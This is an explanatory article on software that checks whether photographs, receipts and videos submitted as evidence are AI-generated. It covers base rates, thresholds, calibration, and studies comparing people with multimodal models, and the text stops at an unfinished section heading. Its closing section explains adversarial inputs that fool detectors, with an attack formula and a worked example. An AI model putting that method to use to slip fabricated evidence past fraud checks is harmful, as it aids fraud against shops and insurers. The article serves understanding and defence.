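# Automated verification of AI-generated evidence and human review before irreversible decisions

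## What automated verification of evidence is

Automated verification of evidence is the use of software to judge whether a photograph, recording, document, message or report should count as proof of something. Online shops use it on pictures of damaged goods, insurers on claim files, and police and security teams on recordings and incident reports. A system that does this is called a verifier. A detector is a verifier that examines only an item's content and classifies it as authentic or synthetic. Demand for verifiers, including detectors, has grown because generators, the models that produce synthetic images, sound, video or text, have made such items easy to fabricate.

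### A refund claim, step by step

Suppose a customer tells an online shop that a mug arrived smashed, and the shop asks for a photograph, which the customer uploads. Shops often accept a photograph instead of the returned item because, according to Practical Ecommerce, shipping, handling and inspecting a return can cost more than the goods are worth. The linen retailer Boll & Branch typically ships a replacement as soon as a customer sends a picture of the defect, according to Modern Retail's *From Boll & Branch to Bogg, brands are battling a surge*.

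A detector computes a single number from the image's pixels. Yang, Goenawan and colleagues (2026) describe the usual calculation in *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated*. The number, called a logit and written f(x), can take any value. It is high when the image resembles the synthetic images in the detector's training data and low when it resembles the authentic ones. The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−f(x))) converts the logit to a score between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the image is synthetic. The detector classifies the image as synthetic if the score is above a threshold, which by default is 0.5, equivalent to a logit of zero.

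The shop then applies a business rule to the verdict, without anyone examining the mug itself at any step. If the score is low, the shop issues the refund. If it is high, the shop may refuse the claim, hand it to an employee or close the customer's account. *Zomato CEO Deepinder Goyal exposes rising refund fraud*, an India.com report, describes large shopping and food-delivery platforms that combine image analysis with checks of metadata (information stored in a file about how it was made and edited) and increasingly reject suspicious claims or send them for manual review.

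### Four questions about one photograph

The shop's rule treats four separate questions as one: whether the photograph is authentic, whether the process that produced it is reliable, whether the claim that the mug arrived broken is true, and what the shop should do about it. The detector's score helps answer the first question but is much less useful for the other three.

An item is authentic if it is what the person offering it says it is. US federal courts use nearly the same words, according to *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), written by the judge who chairs the committee that drafts those courts' evidence rules. Authenticity therefore depends on how the item is described. For example, an engineer might use a generator to make a computer animation of a road collision from measured skid marks, and offer it openly as a reconstruction. The animation is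 authentic, and it may be accurate too. A detector that flags it as synthetic is correct, but the court already knows that. For the picture of the mug, "authentic" and "not synthetic" coincide because the customer offers it as a photograph.

Reliability is whether a process tends to give correct results. Furman's committee treats it as a separate problem from deepfakes. Its example is a program that compares two works of art. Nobody disputes that the output came from the program, but the program may be wrong in ways that are hard to see from outside. Courts sometimes merge reliability with authenticity (a later section covers their rules). *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, cites a case about Google Earth screenshots of a roof. The court relied on an earlier ruling that a party must establish Google Earth's "reliability and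 accuracy" to authenticate such images, although authenticity alone would require only that the screenshots came from Google Earth. In the refund case, the reliability question applies to both the customer's camera and the shop's detector.

An authentic photograph can still support a false claim. A driver can send an insurer an unedited picture of a dented door that belongs to somebody else's car. A detector should pass such a picture because it is authentic, even though the claim is false. Modern Retail mentions fraudsters who did much the same before image generators existed, using genuine photographs of damaged products from review sites. A fabricated picture can also, at least in principle, support a true claim. For example, a customer who has already thrown away a broken mug might generate a picture of it. Exposing the fabrication might not end the shop's obligation. Under UK guidance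 quoted in Media Drum World's *Shops face AI-faked photos of ‘broken’ goods in refund claims* (2026), within six months of a sale the seller must repair or replace a faulty item unless the seller can prove that it was not faulty when bought.

Some evidence is only partly genuine, so a single verdict of "authentic" or "synthetic" can't describe it accurately. For example, a customer sent Bogg Bag, a maker of moulded plastic totes, a photo of a bag with twisted straps, and the company replied with instructions for straightening them. The customer then reported a rip and sent a second photo, which according to Modern Retail was the first one with damage added. The bag and its twisted straps were probably real, but the rip appears to have been AI-generated.

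The right action for the shop depends on the answers to the other questions and on how bad each mistake would be. A high score may be enough reason to ask for the mug back but not to close an account, and some actions do harm that can't be undone later.

### Three ways of checking

The claim of torn sheets that alarmed Boll & Branch went through three kinds of check. Scott Tannen, the chief executive, judged the rip by its appearance and saw that it did not resemble the way cotton frays. One image carried an AI watermark, a record attached to the item. The customer-service team then tried to test the claim against something outside the submitted photographs by asking the customer to show the damage on a video call, but the customer never answered.

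People and detectors judge appearance by different cues. People tend to notice when a scene makes no sense. The Welsh ceramics firm Naetive Studio doubted a picture of a smashed mug because the fragments did not form a whole mug. Infobae's *Pequeños comercios de Reino Unido denuncian reembolsos fraudulentos* (2026) adds that the staff knew what their product looked like when damaged. Yofi, a fraud-prevention company, rejected a picture of a supposed make-up spill because the boxes in it were dry. Detectors rely more on statistical traces such as frequency noise or inconsistent edges. Yang and colleagues argue that many detectors learn little beyond the traces of the generators in their training data, so by default they classify an image from an unfamiliar generator as real because it lacks those traces.

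Attached records include ordinary metadata, watermarks and provenance records, which are signed accounts of where an item came from and how it was edited. They can settle a case quickly. The insurer Admiral caught a false claim for designer shoes when metadata showed digital editing in a second photograph, which the customer had sent to reassure the claims handlers. But a missing record proves little. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) reports that OpenAI's checking service found the SynthID watermark in 36 of 200 images from an OpenAI generator and in none of 200 real photographs. The social network X also strips provenance metadata from files on upload, so even honest users' pictures arrive without it.

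An independent test checks a claim without relying on the evidence submitted for it. The shop has the mug sent back and inspects it. An investigator phones the witness whose statement is in the file, using a number found outside the file. A software team that receives a fault report follows the reported steps on its own copy of the program to see whether the fault appears, and the result doesn't depend on how polished the report is.

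The three ways differ most in what an attacker can do to them. Someone who controls only the item controls everything that a judgement of appearance depends on, and can keep generating pictures until one looks right. They can also delete an attached record or edit an unsigned one, but ordinarily can't produce a valid signature without the signer's secret key. They can't influence the result of an independent test, because a more convincing picture of a smashed mug doesn't change the condition of the customer's actual mug.

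However, many attackers control more than the item being verified. Modern Retail describes customers who fabricate the police reports that a retailer has requested as corroboration, and others who forge receipts for returned parcels. Supporting documents from the same customer therefore need verification too. Physical returns can also be faked. In one established scheme, scammers alter the labels on empty boxes so that tracking data shows a delivery near the warehouse. The warehouse therefore has to open the box to verify a return.

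Attackers can also avoid the test. One customer claimed that a pair of trainers costing more than $600 had arrived scuffed and stained. When the shipping insurer asked for a video, the customer replied that there had been glass in the box and the shoes were already in the bin. The customer may have been lying, but people do throw away boxes with broken glass in them. The customer in the Naetive case stopped replying, and Media Drum World notes that nobody has shown that this customer did anything unlawful. An independent test can also settle only part of a dispute. If a customer returns a broken mug, the seller can confirm the damage but not whether it happened in the post or after delivery, which is one reason for sellers to keep their own packing photographs.

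Hannah Marriott, a lecturer at Cardiff Business School, told the BBC that the simplest fix is to ask for the item back. This seems right for a small maker, but it works poorly at high volume, because sellers accepted photographs to avoid the cost of inspecting returns. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), which assembled a test set of photographs like those submitted in civil disputes, showing anything from clothing defects to car and plant damage, describes these cases as "high-volume, low-value" and considers automated checking especially promising for them. The pressure to judge by appearance is therefore greatest for low-value claims.

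### Error rates, base rates and thresholds

Four quantities describe how a detector behaves in use. Sensitivity is the share of synthetic items it flags as synthetic. The false-positive rate is the share of authentic items it wrongly flags. The base rate is the share of synthetic items among all items submitted, and it does not depend on the detector. The threshold is the score above which the detector flags an item.

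*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) gives the example of a detector with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate, at a base rate of 1%. Applied to 10,000 refund photographs, those rates give the following counts.

| | Flagged as synthetic | Passed as authentic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic photographs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Authentic photographs | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| All photographs | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

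The detector wrongly flags one honest customer in a hundred, but more than half of the customers it flags are honest. Of 189 flagged photographs, 90 are synthetic, so the detector's precision, the share of flagged items that are synthetic, is about 48%. With base rate π, sensitivity S and false-positive rate F, precision equals πS / (πS + (1 − π)F). The same figure follows from the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a flag is for a synthetic item than for an authentic one. Here the ratio is 90% divided by 1%, or 90. Before the flag, the odds that a photograph was synthetic were 1 to 99. The flag multiplies them by 90, giving odds of 90 to 99, slightly worse than even.

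The same detector's precision varies greatly with the base rate. If half of the photographs were synthetic, as in many laboratory test sets, 99% of flags would be correct. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives the example of a defence against fraudulent calls and similar interactions that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1% of legitimate contacts. If one in a thousand contacts is an attack, only 8.3% of the defence's interventions stop a real attack. The paper also warns that organisations rarely know their base rate precisely. The base rate for refund photographs, for example, is unclear. Bogg Bag sees suspected fakes only a couple of times a month, and the industry estimate that about 14% of retail returns are fraudulent covers every kind of fraud, most of which involves no generated image.

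If the detector's sensitivity stays at 90%, only 10 of the 9,811 passed photographs are synthetic, so they look safe by comparison. Sensitivity may be lower for images from a generator that is new to the detector, which is why *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* says that a pass is not evidence of authenticity.

Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, because the scores of authentic and synthetic images overlap. Suppose the shop lowers its threshold and the detector now catches 97 of the 100 synthetic photographs instead of 90. It might also wrongly flag 495 authentic ones instead of 99. Raising the threshold would prevent most of those false flags but miss more synthetic photographs. The shop needs a better detector or another kind of evidence to reduce both errors at once.

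The default threshold of 0.5 is arbitrary and gives very different false-positive rates across detectors. When *REALIS* (2026) applied it to a range of detectors, three flagged less than 1% of real images, while another, EFFORT, flagged between 52% and 59%. An alternative is to choose the false-positive rate first and set the threshold to match. *Real-Anchored Complementary Evidence for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) does this with 5,000 authentic images and a target of 5%. It ranks their scores from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at the 4,751st, so that about 5% of them score higher. The method needs no synthetic images, but it relies on future authentic images resembling the 5,000. A shop that calibrated on sharp catalogue pictures could not count on a 5% rate for dim, blurred photos from customers.

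Calibration, in its general sense, is the match between scores and frequencies. A detector is well calibrated if, among all the images it scores at 0.8, about 80% are synthetic. A change in the base rate is enough to make it miscalibrated. Yang and colleagues show that the logit of a well-trained detector includes the odds of its training data, so a detector trained on equal numbers of real and synthetic images assumes even odds. If it then runs on a stream where 1% of images are synthetic, and nothing else changes, Bayes' theorem gives an image scored at 0.9 only about an 8% probability of being synthetic, and an image needs a score of 0.99 to reach 50%. They correct this by shifting every logit by one constant, estimated from a small sample of the new stream, which works to the extent that all the scores have drifted by about the same amount.

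Good calibration on a test set does not guarantee useful flags. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compared an ensemble, which combines several detectors, with a single detector called AIDE-ProGAN. The ensemble had about a third of the single detector's calibration error but more than nine times the false-positive rate. At a 1% base rate, 13% of the ensemble's flags were correct, compared with 57% of the single detector's.

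The right threshold therefore depends on what a flag will trigger. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) set its thresholds by weighting the two errors equally, but notes that real users seldom should: a fraud-screening desk may accept many false alarms so that few fakes escape review, while a service that rules on whether an artist's work is human-made needs very few false alarms. The mug seller could reasonably use two thresholds, a low one for asking to see the mug and a much higher one for refusing the refund. It could also run the detector only on expensive orders. If fraudsters favour expensive goods, the base rate of fraud among the checked claims rises, so precision rises even though the detector is unchanged.

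## How accurately models and people recognise synthetic evidence

The mug seller can calculate how strongly a flag suggests that a picture is synthetic only if it has a sensitivity and a false-positive rate measured on pictures like the ones its customers send. Earlier test sets of synthetic media mostly contained faces. Jinzhe Tan, Ali Ekber Cinar and Karim Benyekhlef of the Université de Montréal built a test set from ordinary dispute evidence for *Can You Trust What You See?* and showed the same pictures to people and models.

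### The SLED-1400 experiment

The SLED-1400 dataset starts from 200 authentic photographs, 20 in each of ten categories that include car damage, spoiled food, clothing defects and receipts. The researchers took them from public repositories and the web, and preferred pictures with the blur and clumsy framing of real claims over studio-quality shots. GPT-4o then described each photograph in detail, and six generators each produced one picture from the description, which gave 1,200 synthetic counterparts. The researchers did not select the best of several attempts, as a fraudster could, so the fakes in SLED-1400 may be easier to spot than those in a carefully prepared claim.

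The 136 online participants were adults without forensic training. Each saw 20 pictures, half of them synthetic, and answered "real", "synthetic" or "unsure" with a confidence rating from 1 to 7. Four multimodal models (language models that accept images as well as text) judged all 1,400 pictures. They were OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-235B. Tan and colleagues also ran three older specialised detectors at the usual threshold of 0.5. The table shows how often people, the four models and the best of those detectors (ViT-Det) flagged each generator's pictures as synthetic, excluding "unsure" answers.

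| Source of the pictures | People | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.1 | Qwen3-VL | ViT-Det |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro-Image | 48.5% | 14.0% | 7.0% | 1.5% | 1.0% | 11.0% |
| Flux-2-Max | 51.0% | 35.0% | 35.0% | 3.5% | 5.5% | 4.0% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 52.5% | 28.0% | 24.5% | 5.0% | 1.5% | 7.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 62.4% | 70.0% | 58.0% | 17.5% | 15.5% | 8.0% |
| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 | 83.1% | 99.5% | 98.5% | 71.8% | 76.0% | 10.5% |
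| Qwen-Image-Plus | 93.0% | 100% | 100% | 95.4% | 95.0% | 14.5% |
| All six generators | 65.4% | 57.8% | 53.8% | 32.2% | 32.4% | 9.2% |
| Authentic photographs | 35.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.5% at most |

Whether a fake is caught depends far more on the generator than on the judge. Every model caught at least 95% of the Qwen-Image-Plus pictures, and none caught more than 14% of those from Gemini-3-Pro-Image. The other two specialised detectors did worse than ViT-Det. CNNDetect caught 1.2% of all the fakes, and UnivFD caught none.

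People and models also make different kinds of errors. People wrongly flagged 35.8% of the authentic photographs as synthetic, while the models flagged none of them but missed over half of the fakes. People flagged 48.5% of the Gemini-3-Pro-Image fakes, which the study describes as no better than chance. That is slightly too harsh, because people flagged these fakes more often than they flagged authentic photographs. Their flags therefore carried a little information, but not enough to justify refusing a refund.

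People's mistakes depended on the kind of item. They wrongly flagged 51.3% of authentic receipts, often because of creases, warping and uneven alignment, which are normal on thermal paper. They were too trusting of pictures of damaged electronics and missed 43.1% of the fakes. A shop that simply told its staff to be more suspicious would therefore handle receipts worse.

These rates come from lay people in an artificial setting. The participants knew that some pictures were synthetic, could not zoom in and had no claim history. Tan and colleagues warn that the overall human accuracy of 64.8% does not represent the accuracy of judges, lawyers or trained forensic examiners. Nearly all the written explanations (98%) were in Chinese, so most participants were probably Chinese speakers, which might have affected their accuracy on receipts printed in other languages.

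### Confidence and abstention

People's confidence showed to some extent when to trust their answers, which can make even a mediocre judge useful. Their accuracy rose from about 30% at confidence level 2 to 82% at level 7 (complete certainty). Slower answers were less accurate, with the fastest fifth (median 12 seconds) 72.0% correct and the slowest fifth (median 123 seconds) 60.6% correct. This suggests that people who study a convincing fake for two minutes seldom recognise it, but it doesn't prove that haste is harmless, because hard pictures probably take longer.

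The models gave almost all their answers at confidence level 6 or 7. GPT-5.1 was right 65% of the time at level 5 and 29% at level 7. If the seven levels stand for probabilities of being correct between 50% and 100%, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.20 for people and between 0.32 and 0.54 for the models.

That comparison is unfair to the models, however, because people saw equal numbers of authentic and synthetic pictures, whereas six-sevenths of the models' pictures were synthetic. A model that rarely flags anything scores much lower on such a mix. On an even mix, GPT-5.1 would have been right about 66% of the time, which still leaves a gap of roughly 0.3. Gemini 3 Flash would have been right about 79% of the time, with a gap close to the human one.

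The models' confidence ratings also provide information beyond their verdicts. Tan and colleagues combined each verdict with its confidence rating into a single score for how synthetic a picture looked, then checked how often a synthetic picture scored higher than an authentic one. This happened 81% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash, 78% for Gemini 3 Pro, 75% for GPT-5.1, 69% for people and 61% for Qwen3-VL. Most of the models therefore separate the two groups better than people do, but they call a picture synthetic only when the signs are very strong. A lower threshold would catch more fakes, but it is hard to set one because nearly all the answers are at the top of the seven-point confidence scale.

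The models almost never answered "unsure", so a shop could not rely on that answer to tell staff when to take over. Three of the four models never gave it, and GPT-5.1 gave it for 9 of 1,400 pictures, all of them synthetic. People chose "unsure" in 146 of 2,720 answers, and 94 of those were about authentic photographs.

### Errors that judges share

Asking several models instead of one helps only if they make different mistakes. Tan and colleagues recorded which pictures each judge got right and calculated the correlation between every pair of judges. A correlation of 1 means that two judges were right and wrong on exactly the same pictures, and 0 means that their results were unrelated. The correlation was between 0.66 and 0.84 for pairs of models, compared with between 0.26 and 0.34 for people and any one model.

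All four models missed the same 38.8% of the synthetic pictures. The models missed about 56% on average, so if their errors were independent, all four would miss the same picture only about 9.9% of the time (0.56⁴). All four also caught the same 27.4%, compared with the 3.7% expected if their errors were independent.

Much of this agreement arises because pictures from Gemini-3-Pro-Image are hard for every model and pictures from Qwen-Image-Plus are easy for every model. If the models' errors were otherwise independent, all four would be expected to miss 29% of pictures, calculated by multiplying their miss rates for each generator and averaging over the six generators. The actual figure of 38.8% is higher because some individual pictures were unusually hard for all the models.

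Combining models helps little. Flagging a picture whenever any of the four models flags it would catch 61.2% of the fakes, compared with 57.8% for Gemini 3 Flash alone. A later section covers a similar problem with models that check text.

People add more, partly because they ask whether a scene makes sense. One synthetic picture showed burnt toast on a plate with freshly diced tomatoes. A participant judged it synthetic because nobody would serve burnt food that way, while all four models called it real with confidence 6 or 7. People were right where most models were wrong on 18.8% of pictures, and the models were right where most people were wrong on 10.4%. Both were wrong on 15.2%, so no combination of their verdicts could have given the right answer in those cases.

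The human verdicts in this comparison are noisy, though. Participants gave 1,308 verdicts on roughly 800 or more synthetic pictures, so the "human" answer for each fake usually came from one or two people. Random individual mistakes lower a correlation, so a larger panel's answers might correlate with the models' more strongly than 0.26 to 0.34. In that case, the benefit of combining people with models would come partly from asking more people.

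### Distribution shift

Specialised detectors did so badly on SLED-1400 probably because of distribution shift, a difference between a detector's training data and the data it receives in use. An unfamiliar generator may not leave the traces that a detector learned to recognise, and compressing or resizing a file can erase them. Unusual processing can also leave similar traces in an authentic photograph, so distribution shift can raise the false-positive rate as well as lower sensitivity.

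The damage this does depends on whether the scores still rank synthetic images above authentic ones. A new threshold repairs the detector if every score has shifted by the same amount, as in the correction by Yang and colleagues, but no threshold helps if the scores of authentic and synthetic images have become mixed together. The usual measure of ranking is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen synthetic item scores higher than a randomly chosen authentic one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. UnivFD flagged none of the SLED fakes at its default threshold, but that result alone isn't enough to tell which kind of failure occurred.

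Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection*, tested four recent detectors on images from two current generators. The detectors score between 91% and 98% on two older benchmarks, but their accuracy fell to between 57% and 83% on GPT Image2 and to between 72% and 81% on Nano Banana2. One detector, PGC, wrongly flagged 80.6% of authentic pictures of natural subjects such as faces, animals and indoor scenes. The team had shrunk, recompressed and slightly blurred all the test images, so the drop reflects both the new generators and ordinary file handling.

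New training data can recover much of the loss. When Zhang and colleagues trained their own detector on half of the new set, it scored between 88% and 96% on the other half. But this requires samples from the new generator, which a detector's developers will always lack at first. *REALIS* also found that retraining has limits. Detectors fine-tuned on its images had an average AUC of 0.87 in its easier condition and 0.65 in its harder one, compared with 0.72 and 0.54 for off-the-shelf detectors.

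Receipts and screenshots also differ from the pictures of objects and scenes on which most detectors were trained. In *TextRich* (2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues tested five detectors on receipts, tables, posters and similar images from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. Four caught between 8% and 17% of the fakes. The fifth, NPR, caught 81% and wrongly flagged about 3% of authentic images. It looks for relationships between neighbouring pixels that generators leave when they enlarge an image.

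The team then resaved the images as moderate-quality JPEGs, and NPR's sensitivity fell to nearly zero in every category. The original 81% may also be too high, because the generated images were PNG files, which discard no image detail, while some of the authentic ones were JPEGs. NPR could have been responding partly to the difference in format. Phones and websites routinely recompress pictures, so uploads from honest customers and fraudsters alike may reach the shop compressed enough that NPR would miss nearly all the generated ones.

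A general-purpose model, Qwen3.5-27B, caught 85% of the fake receipts in the same test and wrongly flagged fewer than 4% of the authentic ones. It caught only 7% of the fake tables. It did much better on receipts than SLED's lay participants did, although the receipts and generators were different.

Video detectors can perform much worse on synthetic crisis footage than on public reference data. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 16,056 synthetic clips, which nine generators made from text prompts and the first frames of 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other emergencies. Seven conventional detectors had AUCs between 0.68 and 0.99 on public reference data, but their average AUCs on the crisis clips were between 0.44 and 0.57. These are close to chance (0.5), so changing the detection threshold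 would not have made the detectors reliable. Multimodal models fine-tuned to recognise generated video caught 46.0% of the synthetic clips before the researchers simulated the effects of sharing on social media, and 1.4% afterwards.

Competitions give the most favourable evidence, because entrants know to expect unfamiliar generators and damaged files. *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) supplied training images from 20 generators and reserved most of the stronger generators for testing. Across its stages, the contest used 42 generators and 36 kinds of alteration, from blur and compression to attempts to erase watermarks. The organisers applied one to five alterations in sequence to half of the test images. The contest had 511 registered participants, and 20 teams submitted valid final solutions.

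The winning team, MICV, reached an average AUC of 0.997 on unaltered images and 0.972 on altered ones. The ninth-placed team, Shallow Real, scored 0.834 on altered images but 0.995 on unaltered ones, so a buyer who compared the two systems only on unaltered images would see little difference between them.

MICV's impressive AUC of 0.972 doesn't show that a detector works on images from a generator absent from its training data, because the team had added millions of its own training images, including output from commercial generators such as GPT-Image and Nano Banana Pro. The AUC also doesn't show how many fakes the system catches at a false-positive rate a shop could tolerate.

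*Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (Hopf, Timofte and colleagues, 2026) describes a companion contest that focused on face deepfakes in degraded images and drew 57 final submissions. Much like MICV, the best entries combined several large pretrained models and trained them on deliberately damaged images.

### Newer models and larger studies of people

The models in SLED-1400 date from late 2025, and newer ones behave differently. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on 66 real portraits and two AI versions of each, made by ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3 in July 2025. They had already run the same task with 1,667 adults. Both people and models saw four labelled examples first.

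In June 2026, the best models only matched adults in their twenties and thirties at telling AI portraits from real ones. A month later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8% (the average of its accuracy on real and AI portraits), compared with 88.5% for adults in their twenties. In its worst run, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 identified all 132 AI portraits but also flagged 22.7% of the real ones. Its average over five further runs, with different examples, implies a false-positive rate of at most about 16%, well above the zero in SLED-1400.

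False-positive rates varied widely across the 19 models. Claude Opus 4.8 flagged 68% of the real portraits, while Llama 4 Maverick flagged fewer than 2% of them but caught only 9% of the ChatGPT-4o versions. Across six runs, the average model changed its answer at least once on about a quarter of the portraits. A shop therefore can't assume that one model's error rate will hold for its successor, or even for the same model with a different prompt.

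Better scores on portraits don't show that the hard generators have become easier to detect, because the portraits came from generators about a year older than the models that judged them. *Beyond Generation* (2026) tested six models on AI-generated faces, including some from newer generators. The best model, GPT-5.2, averaged 78.8%. Across all six models, detection averaged 80.6% for images from Flux.2 Pro and 50.4% for images from Gemini 3. The related generator Flux-2-Max was among the hardest in SLED-1400, so difficulty seems to depend on the subject and the version as well as on the generator's family. Output from Gemini 3 was the hardest to detect in both studies.

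People also did much better on these portraits than on SLED-1400. The 1,667 adults averaged 85%, ranging from about 88% for people in their twenties to 66% for those in their sixties. They wrongly flagged only about 14% of the real portraits. Kim and colleagues contrast this with a recent meta-analysis in which people detected deepfakes at near-chance rates. They suggest that the narrow, clean task helped, and that people may be learning what synthetic pictures look like. The older generators and the labelled examples probably also explain part of the difference from SLED-1400.

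Newer fakes are not always harder for people to recognise. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) showed 524 participants faces from five generators released between 2020 and 2025. Accuracy depended strongly on the generator but did not consistently fall as the generators got newer. Training people to spot typical flaws improved results under most conditions, and training in one generator's particular flaws usually helped more than general advice. Among the 342 people who returned five months later, accuracy had not dropped significantly. Earlier attempts at training had mixed results, and one had almost no benefit, so the content of the training seems to matter.

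People have more trouble with video. In a study by Liang and colleagues, reviewers recognised 68.6% of the crisis clips from open-source generators and 52.9% of those from closed ones, with a low of 40.7% for Seedance 2.0. All five reviewers mistook the same 633 synthetic clips for real ones. When those clips were mixed with genuine ones, Google's Gemini was right 54.7% of the time, so it would have given the reviewers little help with the clips that fooled them all. There is less evidence on audio. Tan and colleagues cite a large cross-country experiment by Frank and colleagues (2024) in which people often did no better than chance on images, audio and text.

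The largest remaining gap is in data on experts' accuracy. None of the participants in SLED-1400 had forensic training, and the 1,667 adults in the portrait study were a general sample. These rates should not be used to estimate a forensic examiner's accuracy, because an examiner with the original file, the camera and time to run tests has a different task from someone looking at a small picture on a website.

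### What a verdict proves

If 5% of the photographs a shop receives are synthetic, the odds that a particular photograph is synthetic are 1 to 19 before anyone examines it. A flag multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, as in the refund example. A pass multiplies them by the share of synthetic items that pass divided by the share of authentic items that pass.

For a lay person in SLED-1400, the ratio for a flag is 0.654 / 0.358, or about 1.8. A flag therefore raises the odds that the photograph is synthetic to about 1.8 to 19, which increases the probability from 5% to about 9%. The photograph is still far more likely to be authentic.

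The models flagged none of the 200 authentic photographs, but that sample is too small to establish that their true false-positive rate is zero, which would make the likelihood ratio infinite. A model with a true rate of 1.5% would still have about a 5% chance of making no errors on 200 photographs, so 1.5% is a reasonable upper bound. The four models made 800 decisions in total, but all on the same 200 photographs, so the larger number doesn't justify a tighter bound. With this bound and an average sensitivity of 0.441, the likelihood ratio is at least 29, and the probability that a flagged photograph is synthetic is at least 61%.

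The next table applies the same calculation to several judges, always with a base rate of 5%.

| Judge and kind of fake | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Probability synthetic after a flag | Probability synthetic after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay person, all SLED generators | 65.4% | 35.8% | 9% | 2.8% |
| Lay person, Gemini-3-Pro-Image only | 48.5% | 35.8% | 7% | 4.1% |
| Average SLED model, all generators | 44.1% | 1.5% at most | at least 61% | 2.9% |
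| Average SLED model, Gemini-3-Pro-Image only | 5.9% | 1.5% at most | at least 17% | about 4.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, portraits | 87.1% | 1.5% | 75% | 0.7% |
| Claude Fable 5, portraits | 100% | 22.7% | 19% | below 0.2% |

The rows for Gemini-3-Pro-Image matter most for fraud, because a fraudster can choose the generator that detectors handle worst (the next section covers more deliberate attacks). If all the fakes come from this generator, a model's flag guarantees only a 17% probability that an image is fake. A pass lowers that probability from 5% to about 4.7%, which gives a shop almost no more reason to pay a refund than it had before the check.

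Claude Fable 5 shows the opposite pattern on portraits. A photograph it flags as synthetic is still probably authentic, but a pass is strong evidence of authenticity, at least when tested against two generators from 2025. The model could clear most honest customers quickly, but its flags would be a poor basis for accusing anyone.

Several of these figures are based on very few mistakes. The 1.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from one wrongly flagged portrait out of 66, and a second would have lowered the probability that a flagged image is synthetic from 75% to about 60%. The SLED bound assumes that a shop's authentic photographs resemble the 200 in the test. Those came from public sources, so the models may have encountered some in training, and customers' own pictures could produce more false flags.

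Multiplying likelihood ratios across several models is valid only if their errors are independent. If the four SLED models erred independently, a pass from all four would reduce the probability that an item is fake from 5% to about 0.5%. But all four missed the same 38.8% of the fakes, so four passes reduce it only to about 2%.

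## Adversarial inputs to detectors

The six generators behind SLED-1400 made their pictures without reference to any detector. A fraudster can instead use an adversarial input, which is a picture chosen or altered to fool a detector.

Unlike adversarial inputs, ordinary hard cases are not made or chosen to cause a detector's mistakes. A detector might flag a genuine till receipt because the paper is creased, or pass a fake because its generator is new. Test sets measure how often such mistakes happen by chance, which can be far less often than when somebody is looking for them. Suppose a detector catches 90% of fakes and its misses fall at random. A fraudster who can try ten different pictures on a copy of the detector has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of finding at least one that passes, without altering any of them.

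Deliberate alterations can reduce a classifier's accuracy much more than random noise. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" for inputs altered in this way. It reported that a classifier still recognised 51% of handwritten digits after random noise had made them hardly readable to people. Alterations about a sixteenth as strong, computed to cause errors, reduced accuracy to zero.

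### How small changes add up

An attack resembles training in reverse. Training adjusts a detector's weights, the internal numbers that determine its scores, so as to reduce the loss. The loss is a measure of error that is low when the detector is confidently right and high when it is confidently wrong. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the picture to raise the loss. If x is the picture, y its true label, f the detector and δ the change, the attacker's problem is:

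maximise loss(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The limit ε keeps the change small. Some researchers apply it to the largest change in any one pixel value, and others to the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Szegedy and colleagues studied the closely related problem of finding the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label.

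*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why tiny changes to an input can fool a classifier. In a linear detector, the logit is a weighted sum of the inputs. Such a detector might have 10,000 inputs, the brightness values of a small grey picture on a scale from 0 to 1, with every weight either 0.02 or −0.02. A fake with a logit of 1 gets a score of 73% synthetic. The attacker lowers each input that has a positive weight by 0.01 and raises each input that has a negative weight by 0.01. Each change lowers the logit by only 0.0002, but all 10,000 together lower it by 2. The logit falls to −1 and the score to 27%.

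A change of 0.01 is between two and three of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, too little for most people to notice. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the logit by about 0.02 and leaving the score at about 73%. An attacker's changes shift the logit by ε × m × n, where ε is the size of each change, m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs, so an attacker can shift the logit further in a larger picture.

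Real detectors are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that common neural networks behave almost linearly when their inputs change only slightly. As evidence, they altered images of digits using a one-step calculation based on that assumption, and a classifier misread 89.4% of the altered images.

The limit on the size of changes is more useful for research than for describing fraud. A fraudster who fabricates a picture of a smashed mug has no original to stay close to, and can change the picture freely as long as it shows a convincing smashed mug. A detector that withstands every small change may therefore fail against a larger one.

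### What the attacker knows

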